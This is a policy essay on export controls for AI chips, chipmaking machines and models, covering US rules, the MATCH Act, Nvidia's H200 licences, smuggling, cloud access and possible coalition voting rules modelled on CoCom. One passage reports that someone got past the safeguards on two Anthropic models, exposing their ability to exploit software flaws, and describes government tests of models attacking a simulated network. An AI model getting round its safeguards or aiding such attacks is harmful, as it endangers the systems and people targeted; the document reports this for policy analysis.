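In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, without waiting for the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration, writes most of the rules and issues the licences. It has expanded the controls several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for the most advanced AI.

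The United States could act almost alone on chips. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, but American rules cover them there too. BIS extended its authority over foreign-made advanced chips to shipments anywhere in the world, and kept that reach when it revised the rules in November 2026.

Chipmaking machines were harder for the United States to control, because Chinese plants could buy from the Dutch firm ASML or from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are older technology than EUV. Neither government named China in its rules.

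These measures did not fully match the American ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, complains that Chinese firms imported hundreds of older DUV machines. The firms used multi-patterning, which exposes each chip several times, to make more advanced chips than these machines could print in one pass. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". Both statements may be true, since sales that the Dutch government allowed ASML to make do not count as leakage.

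### A Dutch machine under American law

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington its strongest claim over other countries' sales. The older reexport rules mostly depended on how much of a product was American. This rule depends on how the product was made. Suppose ASML wants to ship a DUV machine from the Netherlands to a chip plant in China. The rule works in four steps:

1. **The type of machine.** BIS checks whether the machine is on its list of controlled chipmaking equipment.
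2. **How ASML made it.** The rule applies if ASML used certain American technology or software, or if the machine contains a chip from a plant that used them.
3. **The destination.** The rule covers machines going to China and some other countries, and a related version covers machines going to particular companies.
4. **Exemptions.** If the first three conditions hold and no exemption applies, ASML needs a licence from BIS as well as one from the Dutch government.

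ASML could hardly avoid the second condition by replacing its American suppliers, as some firms did in CoCom's time. It makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, and nearly every modern machine contains chips made with American tools.

The fourth step is why the Dutch government still decides. When BIS issued a version of the rule for chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The exemption depends on American goodwill, and an earlier case suggests what Washington expects in return. In October 2023 the United States used a related rule on American parts to claim the right to license two older ASML models if they were going to plants that made advanced chips. It would give up that claim if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government recovered the power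 to decide by adopting the control that the United States wanted, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington.

### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress would add a deadline to that kind of pressure. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate has a companion bill.

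The bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. They are Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers ChangXin and Yangtze. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that the sponsors want to cover whole companies because a firm could otherwise buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one. The bill also covers servicing for machines already in China, which need spare parts and maintenance to keep working.

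Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their machines. The office of Senator Kim, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, describes a slightly looser test, under which allies would have to show progress within the 150 days. The administration could also use a national security waiver to allow more time.

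Under the Act, the Netherlands and Japan would lose their freedom to license exports of machines that the United States wanted to block, because the American controls would apply even if they refused to match them. BIS would also lose discretion, because Congress would have written the bans into law. An ally's refusal would delay the American control by about five months, whereas in CoCom it could keep an item off the list indefinitely.

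The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when its ministers made their second visit to Washington in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Šefčovič said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

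The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). A few days later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

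These objections resemble the European Community's protest against the American pipeline sanctions of 1982, but the disagreement is narrower. European governments rejected the purpose of the 1982 ban, while the Dutch government already restricts exports of some machines to China and objects to Washington deciding which others to restrict.

Both sides also have money at stake. ASML earned nearly a third of its revenue in China last year, and 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, puts the share at about 20 per cent this year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. That may be true, but ASML would have reason to say it either way. CoCom's critics could only suspect a commercial motive, but supporters of this bill openly say it would help American equipment makers, which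 already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

Congress had not passed the Act by early December. 快科技 reported on 25 November that the Act's supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill and that the text was still under negotiation.

Another initiative, Pax Silica, would not change who decides on exports. The State Department launched this coalition on AI supply chains in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and other partners. Its founding declaration gave members no vote on each other's export licences.

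### Nvidia's licensed sales to China

The US government began to let Nvidia sell more to China while it was pressing allies to sell less. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit earlier American limits. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and sales were small.

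The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 and can train advanced AI models as well as run them. President Trump said in December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the policy on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for chips like the H200, but they would now review applications case by case if they met several conditions.

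The text in the Federal Register limits total shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number that American customers receive. The exporter has to show that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity away from chips for the United States. Buyers have to screen their customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Each shipment has to pass through the United States for independent testing before it goes to China. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

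The United States approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then held up most deliveries. Deliveries were negligible in July, even though the group of licensed buyers was growing, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August China began admitting limited numbers under its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

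Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or for how long. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. These chips had presumably already passed the American checks, since American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The American licences were still in place, but the Chinese government was keeping out most of the chips.

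Today's system resembles that of the 1970s, when the United States was both CoCom's largest applicant for exceptions and its main objector. American officials again allow an American firm to sell a restricted product to chosen buyers, on conditions, while some of their colleagues want other countries to stop selling their own.

The main difference is that no ally votes on an H200 licence, whereas CoCom's members voted on American requests. The Dutch government had no formal way to object to one or to trade its consent for something it wanted. An H200 licence is therefore closer to the sales that CoCom's members could approve at their own discretion, although those were of less advanced goods.

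American departments also seem less able to delay one another's decisions than they were when the United States answered CoCom requests. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these accounts are right, one official could overcome the kind of disagreement that used to delay requests for months.

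CoCom's members also decided their controls among themselves, whereas Washington has negotiated with China over some of its own controls. The H200 decision followed the summit with Xi. After the same summit, BIS suspended for a year a rule that had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms those companies owned (Federal Register, 2025).

One could defend selling chips while withholding the machines that make them. Each chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, and the seller can stop supplying more, while a lithography machine can help produce chips for many years. Officials in CoCom's time looked hardest at technical data for a similar reason. But the H200 immediately gives a Chinese company the computing power that the American controls were meant to limit. Dutch officials could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales for a policy that Nvidia's licences weaken.

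European governments' public objections to the MATCH Act, however, have mostly been about sovereignty and the harm to ASML. The two American policies also come from different people. The President allowed the H200 sales, while members of Congress wrote the MATCH Act, partly to limit the Commerce Department's discretion.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 numbered more than four times that central estimate. Prosecutors have documented much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100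 and H200 chips to China and other destinations.

American law may cover a chip anywhere in the world, but American agents need local help to search a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia. CoCom's members had the same difficulty with goods that passed through Austria or Switzerland. In one current case, House Democrats want records on whether American officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

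BIS tightened its rules on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Customers headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt, but their suppliers have to report the sales.

The same rule also covers a legal way round the controls, in which a Chinese company that cannot import chips rents time on them in another country's data centre. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200s would reach it, based on Nvidia's published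 specifications. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

The new rule applies even when an American chip is only one component of a foreign-made product and, unlike the reexport rules of 1990, it sets no minimum American share. A reexport licence mainly controlled where a machine could go, whereas the new rule can affect which customers a Malaysian data centre serves after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies, although Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements open to challenge.

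BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS issues the licences, but it does not always decide the policy. The rule is already in force, though companies and foreign governments can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### Model weights and access to models

The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Some American allies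 were in the middle tier and objected strongly, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, shortly before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, in the November 2026 rule.

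The government kept the power to control a particular developer's models. BIS can require a company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic received such a letter for its Mythos and Fable models. It required a licence before the company gave access to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Reports suggest that officials acted because someone had found a way past the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

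Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable, the more widely used one, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who regard the letter as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of model weights, and the government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. The letter also reversed the usual direction of allied export controls by cutting off businesses and government users in allied countries. The government published no criteria and at first gave allies no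 exemption. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

The US government has since set up a more regular process. A June 2026 executive order provides for government review of the most advanced models before release. Other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve who can use their strongest systems. These arrangements give US officials a say over exports without relying on the entry BIS removed in November, and no other country takes part in them.

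American orders have much less effect on models from other countries. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can run without the developer's permission. That month, British and American government evaluators tested its ability to attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. A foreign buyer who was refused an American model could therefore get a weaker substitute elsewhere. China could also restrict the release of its companies' future models, and other governments would have no vote on that decision either.

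## Decision rules for a coalition controlling chips and models

A coalition to control AI chips could be much smaller than CoCom. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that it would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the one to three companies that dominate many of the steps in making advanced chips are based there. The five governments would still have to decide who must agree before the group adds an item to the control list, removes one or allows a single sale.

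### An invented vote among five suppliers

Suppose the five governments form a committee and consider three proposals about sales to a country that worries them. The preferences and supply shares are invented.

- **A lithography machine.** Only a Dutch firm makes it. Every government except the Netherlands wants to ban sales.
- **An etching tool.** American firms supply 50 per cent, Japanese firms 40 per cent and South Korean firms 10 per cent. Every government except Japan wants to ban sales.
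- **A batch of AI chips.** An American firm designs them and a Taiwanese firm makes them, so each government counts as supplying half. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea want to allow the sale as an exception, while the Netherlands and Japan oppose it.

Under the weighted rule, each government's share of the votes equals its share of the item's supply, and a proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass.

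| Proposal | Unanimity | Majority | Weighted by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the lithography machine | Fails | Passes, 4 to 1 | Fails, 0 to 100 |
| Ban the etching tool | Fails | Passes, 4 to 1 | Passes, 60 to 40 |
| Allow the chip sale | Fails | Passes, 3 to 2 | Passes, 100 to 0 |

All three proposals pass under majority voting, but a member that loses the vote can still export. Suppose the buyer wants ten lithography machines a year. If the Netherlands loses the vote and ignores the result, its firm ships all ten, as it would have if the ban had failed. The four governments that voted for the ban have no machines to withhold.

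Outvoting Japan on the etching tool achieves a little more. If the buyer wants 100 tools a year and Japan ignores the ban, it gets only 40 at first, but Japanese firms can then expand and take the orders that American and South Korean firms turned down.

The majority could still prevail over the Netherlands by threatening to withhold something the Dutch firm needed, such as American components, or by paying for the lost sales. Both methods would work equally well without a vote. If those sales earned $1 billion a year, the Netherlands would have a financial reason to comply only if refusing cost it more than that, or if the others offered at least as much.

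Weighting votes by supply avoids bans that the only supplier can ignore. For an item with one supplier, however, it amounts to national discretion, because the Netherlands alone decides about its machine. It also gives the most votes to the governments whose firms would lose the most from a ban. The two governments that profit from the chip sale can approve it over any objection.

A better rule for adding an item would require the consent of every government whose firms supply it or could soon do so. Taiwan could not block a ban on etching tools it does not make, and no supplying government would face a control it had rejected. The rule would not help with the lithography machine, but neither would any other voting rule, because controlling that machine requires Dutch consent.

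### Removing items and letting them expire

The coalition could require four of the five votes to remove an item, so that one government could not keep a control in place after the others had stopped believing in it. The 1987 National Academies panel expected that keeping such controls would lead to lax enforcement.

This rule carries a particular risk for chipmaking machines. If members remove a lithography machine from the list too early, buyers can use it for many years, and a later vote to restore controls won't recover the machines already sold. Members lose some sales if they keep an item on the list too long, but they can remove it the following year. The coalition could reduce the risk by waiting six months before a removal took effect, which would give the dissenting government time to present evidence. It could also allow a limited number of sales first.

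Some items stayed on CoCom's list only because no government had raised them. If each item had an expiry date, a government that wanted to keep the control would have to ask members to renew it.

Renewal should not have to be unanimous, because the least strict member could then remove any item by refusing to renew it. If removal takes four votes out of five, an item stays on the list as long as two governments want to keep it. Letting any two governments renew an item would therefore produce the same result whenever everyone votes. The two rules would differ only if nobody acted, because the item would then lapse under the renewal rule instead of staying on the list.

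Officials might let an important control lapse by accident, just as American agencies sometimes missed CoCom's deadlines for list proposals. An early warning before a control expires would help, as would limiting expiry to less advanced items, which the National Academies panel suggested. The panel also wanted to shorten the review cycle from four years to two, but thought this would probably require a shorter list.

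Regular renewal would also make members reconsider outdated limits. CoCom's fixed limits on computers became too strict, whereas a fixed limit on the computing used to train an AI model becomes too loose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained just below the limit two years from now would be as capable as one trained today with nine times as much computing.

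Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also lets the head of its technical body change certain limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. A chip coalition could use a similar emergency rule to stop buyers from stockpiling while governments negotiate. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Chinese firms bought up chips, lithography machines and chemicals after the United States announced its controls but before its partners announced theirs. Thirty days would have been too short then, because the Dutch controls on lithography machines came eleven months after the American ones. A temporary ban would also have needed Dutch cooperation from the start.

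### Deadlines and the leading state's own sales

To prevent long reserves like CoCom's, a coalition could treat a request as approved if no member objected within, say, 30 days. In the 1980s, the United States applied a version of this rule to its own exports to CoCom countries, for which licensing became automatic after 15 or 30 days.

If requests were approved automatically at a deadline, a government that had not finished its review might object on the last day, and some sales that would have been approved late would be refused. To discourage this, the coalition could require every objection to include a reason that the other members could examine. CoCom did not require this for a reserve. The coalition could also start the review period only when a request was complete, since poor applications caused some of CoCom's delays. Automatic approval would still be unsuitable for lithography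 machines, because members could not reverse a mistake.

CoCom's refusal figures left out sales that the United States had rejected at home, so other members could not tell whether the US government treated American firms as strictly as theirs. In a new coalition, every government could report both the sales it approved and those it refused at home, and a small technical staff could compare similar cases.

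A stronger rule would extend one member's approval to all members. If the United States licensed 100,000 chips of a certain performance for a Chinese company, South Korea could license the same number of comparable chips on the same conditions without a vote. American officials would then know that each exception for Nvidia might also create one for its competitors.

Under this rule, one lax decision could lead to five. The rule might deter a government unsure about granting an exception, but it would work badly if the leading state had already decided to sell. The United States also has little reason to accept outside limits on Nvidia's sales while it can license them alone. Reporting its refusals would be a smaller concession, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could ask for it in return for stricter controls on machines.

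### The 1987 panel's proposals on openness and free trade

Comparing cases requires good records. The National Academies panel proposed a file of precedents, which would have let a small government check, without asking a domestic manufacturer, how members had treated a similar sale. The panel also suggested that members publish information about approved and refused sales after a delay of perhaps six months, with commercially useful details removed. This would have given exporters a better idea of which sales were worth proposing.

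Hiding commercial details would be harder today. CoCom's requests came from many firms, whereas only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and few chipmakers can use them. Readers could probably identify the buyer even if the coalition removed the buyer's name. The coalition could share the full file only with members and publish just the technical limits and the general reasons for its decisions.

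The panel's most ambitious idea was a "community of common controls", whose members would keep strict common controls on exports to the Soviet bloc and remove most controls on trade among themselves. At the time, almost all CoCom countries required licences for exports of controlled dual-use goods even to one another, although direct trade between the United States and Canada generally needed none. Some countries issued bulk licences, which covered many shipments within the West. The panel also wanted to admit advanced countries from outside CoCom, so that the prospect of easier trade would give them a reason to adopt and enforce the common controls.

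Once a chip can move freely among members, a smuggler can export it through whichever member checks exports least carefully. A country might also stay outside the group and profit from selling without restrictions. The panel thought the members could prevent this only by strictly controlling their exports to that country.

### Minimum enforcement standards

A coalition would therefore need minimum enforcement standards before it stopped requiring licences for trade between members. It could require each government to employ enough inspectors and to compare a random sample of shipments with their licences. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, the machines did not match their papers, and nobody compared the two.

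Penalties would also have to exceed what a firm could expect to gain from an illegal sale, unlike Toshiba Machine's fine of about $16,000. Suppose a sale earns $10 million and the firm has a one in five chance of being caught. If it keeps the profit even when caught, a fine of less than $50 million leaves it better off on average.

European law complicates any common standard. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022), in *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation*, explained that the European Commission could not require member states to control items outside the established international regimes. Changing that would have required every member state to agree. National governments could control other items for reasons of "public security", but had rarely used this power, and its limits were unclear. The Dutch government could therefore promise to enforce a coalition's list, but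 could not commit the rest of the European Union to it.

The coalition could punish a member for poor enforcement by again requiring licences for trade with it. This would not need a court, but the threat would be most credible against a government whose goods the others could replace. Requiring licences for trade with the Netherlands again would also disrupt American, South Korean and Taiwanese firms that depend on Dutch machines.

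### Chips, hosted models and released weights

An exception for AI could allow the export of a batch of chips, a customer's access to a model or the release of the model's weights. Governments can limit or undo some of these more than others.

| | What one exception allows | What governments can limit | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A named buyer receives a set number | The number, and with more difficulty the location and use | Future deliveries, but usually not past ones |
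| Hosted access | A named customer uses a model on computers that the developer controls | The customer, the amount of use and the period | Further use, but not what the customer has already learned |
| Released weights | Anyone with enough computing power runs the model | Almost nothing after release | Nothing |

Members could approve 10,000 chips for one data centre and reject the next 10,000. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every transfer in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Inspectors could then audit a random sample of chips. The time a chip takes to respond to a coded message could also help confirm its location, because the response would take longer to arrive if someone had moved the chip far away.

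Belfield also describes features that would give governments power over chips after the sale. A chip could slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed certificate. Under "multiparty control", a group of chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. Each government could then block particular uses as well as sales, and a large customer might have to wait for all of them before every major training run. Delays like CoCom's would be even more harmful if they stopped a data centre already running.

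Most of this technology is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that export controls alone cannot verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were meant for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

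In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But researchers have not systematically tested whether it would still work if a customer disguised the training. For now, a coalition can set the number of chips much more reliably than it can restrict their use.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a customer, as Anthropic did when it switched its models off in June 2026. An exception could therefore run for a fixed period and limit use. Approval by default suits hosted access better than it suits machine sales, because members can stop further use if they made a mistake.

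Checking customers would be harder. Ansari expects cloud companies could soon verify the identity, ownership and stated purpose of customers who rent large amounts of computing. Developers could make similar checks before giving access to a model. But a customer whom one company refuses can go to another or divide its work among several, so companies would need to share information. The French president warned against easy withdrawal.

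A developer that sends a model's weights to one foreign data centre creates a copy that the buyer might leak or lose to thieves. How well any conditions on that transfer work therefore depends on the buyer's security. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, the third of which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached that third level.

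Publishing a model's weights has a much larger effect. Governments cannot approve publication for a hospital and refuse it for an army, because both can download the same file. An exception that allows publication therefore removes the model from control everywhere. Members would have to decide before release and treat the decision like the removal of an item from the control list, with no approval by default.

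Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that developers have already released. They propose limiting large modifications instead, by monitoring the chips needed for further training. This monitoring would not help if the released model were already dangerous. The five governments also could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, so they could control weights only while models from outside the group were clearly weaker.

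### Recent proposals and their decision rules

Belfield combines the controls on chips in a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met safeguards for developing AI. A new International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and monitor compliance. A country could regain access by complying, so the agreement would reward countries for good regulation as well as punish those without it.

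The proposal sets a test for buyers but leaves open how members would vote. If the United States judged a large Nvidia customer compliant and Japan disagreed, the agreement would need a rule for deciding between them.

Belfield expects some countries to resent a division based on who may have advanced chips. Another objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield replies that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips completely, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. This reply is weaker now that the United States has licensed H200 sales to Chinese companies without requiring China to adopt the agreement's safeguards.

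The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has much more detailed rules, but for a different purpose. It is meant to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. China would help run the treaty rather than be its target. The United States and China would initially form its Executive Council and could add other members later. The council could adopt a change only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

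Under the treaty, members could generally expect approval to transfer chips to one another, but they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's consent. The council would have to agree unanimously to any transfer of chipmaking machines, based on the risk that the receiving country would divert them or leave the treaty. Governments would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and update the register every 90 days.

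With only two members, the council would have far fewer vetoes than CoCom. But unless the council expanded, the Netherlands would have no vote on sales of its own chipmaking machines, while Washington and Beijing could each block them. Taiwan makes most AI chips but would not join the council either, so the draft suggests a special arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites. These rules reflect the political power of the United States and China more than control of supply, so they would still depend on Dutch and Taiwanese compliance. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

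American officials and politicians have mostly proposed something closer to CoCom. Casey traces the idea to a House committee that called for a new agreement like CoCom in 1999, three years after the Wassenaar Arrangement began. Interest faded as Washington turned its attention to terrorism, then revived around 2020. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said a "fifth mechanism" was needed alongside the four existing export control regimes. Members of Congress also introduced bills to explore a body that would coordinate American and European controls on technology for China. The calls Casey quotes concern who should belong to the group and what it should control, but do not settle how it would vote.

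### Would cooperation be harder than in CoCom?

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue against reviving CoCom. They accept that one condition is still favourable, since the United States and its allies again dominate the supply of the technology, but they think three others have worsened.

The allies today agree less about the threat from China than CoCom's members did about the threat from the Soviet Union. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances aimed at the Soviet Union, and most of its European members were close to Soviet forces. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China, and the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from it.

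Trade with China is also much more valuable than trade with the Warsaw Pact was. Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. The Biden administration let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send some restricted technology to their factories in China. Lind and Mastanduno see this as putting the coalition's unity ahead of the controls' effectiveness.

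The third change is the lack of a common institution. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government after another. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless oppose creating a formal group, because it would make governments choose publicly between the United States and China. South Korea might refuse to join, and Washington might then punish it. Lind and Mastanduno also expect a formal group to tempt the United States to add controls for other purposes. "CoCom's daughter", a 2022 proposal by Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, would cover human rights and supply chain security as well as military technology.

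Their evidence is strongest on trade. No voting rule would make the Chinese market less important to South Korea or make the Dutch feel more threatened. The evidence is less convincing as an argument against having any institution at all. Some of the stockpiling they describe happened because allies acted at different times, and they acknowledge that a formal group could help align controls. Casey adds that some countries' laws allow export controls only as part of an international effort, so an agreement could give those governments powers they lack.

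The MATCH Act would also force allies to choose, without any formal group. The Netherlands might find it easier to accept a committee in which it could refuse a new control than a deadline set by Congress, but only if the United States gave up the option of imposing the same control alone. The United States never gave up that option in CoCom.

A short control list would make membership less burdensome, and Lind and Mastanduno also want controls limited to technology with direct military importance. South Korea might still stay out to protect its trade with China. The other four governments could then agree unanimously to ban exports of advanced memory chips, but South Korean firms could keep selling them.
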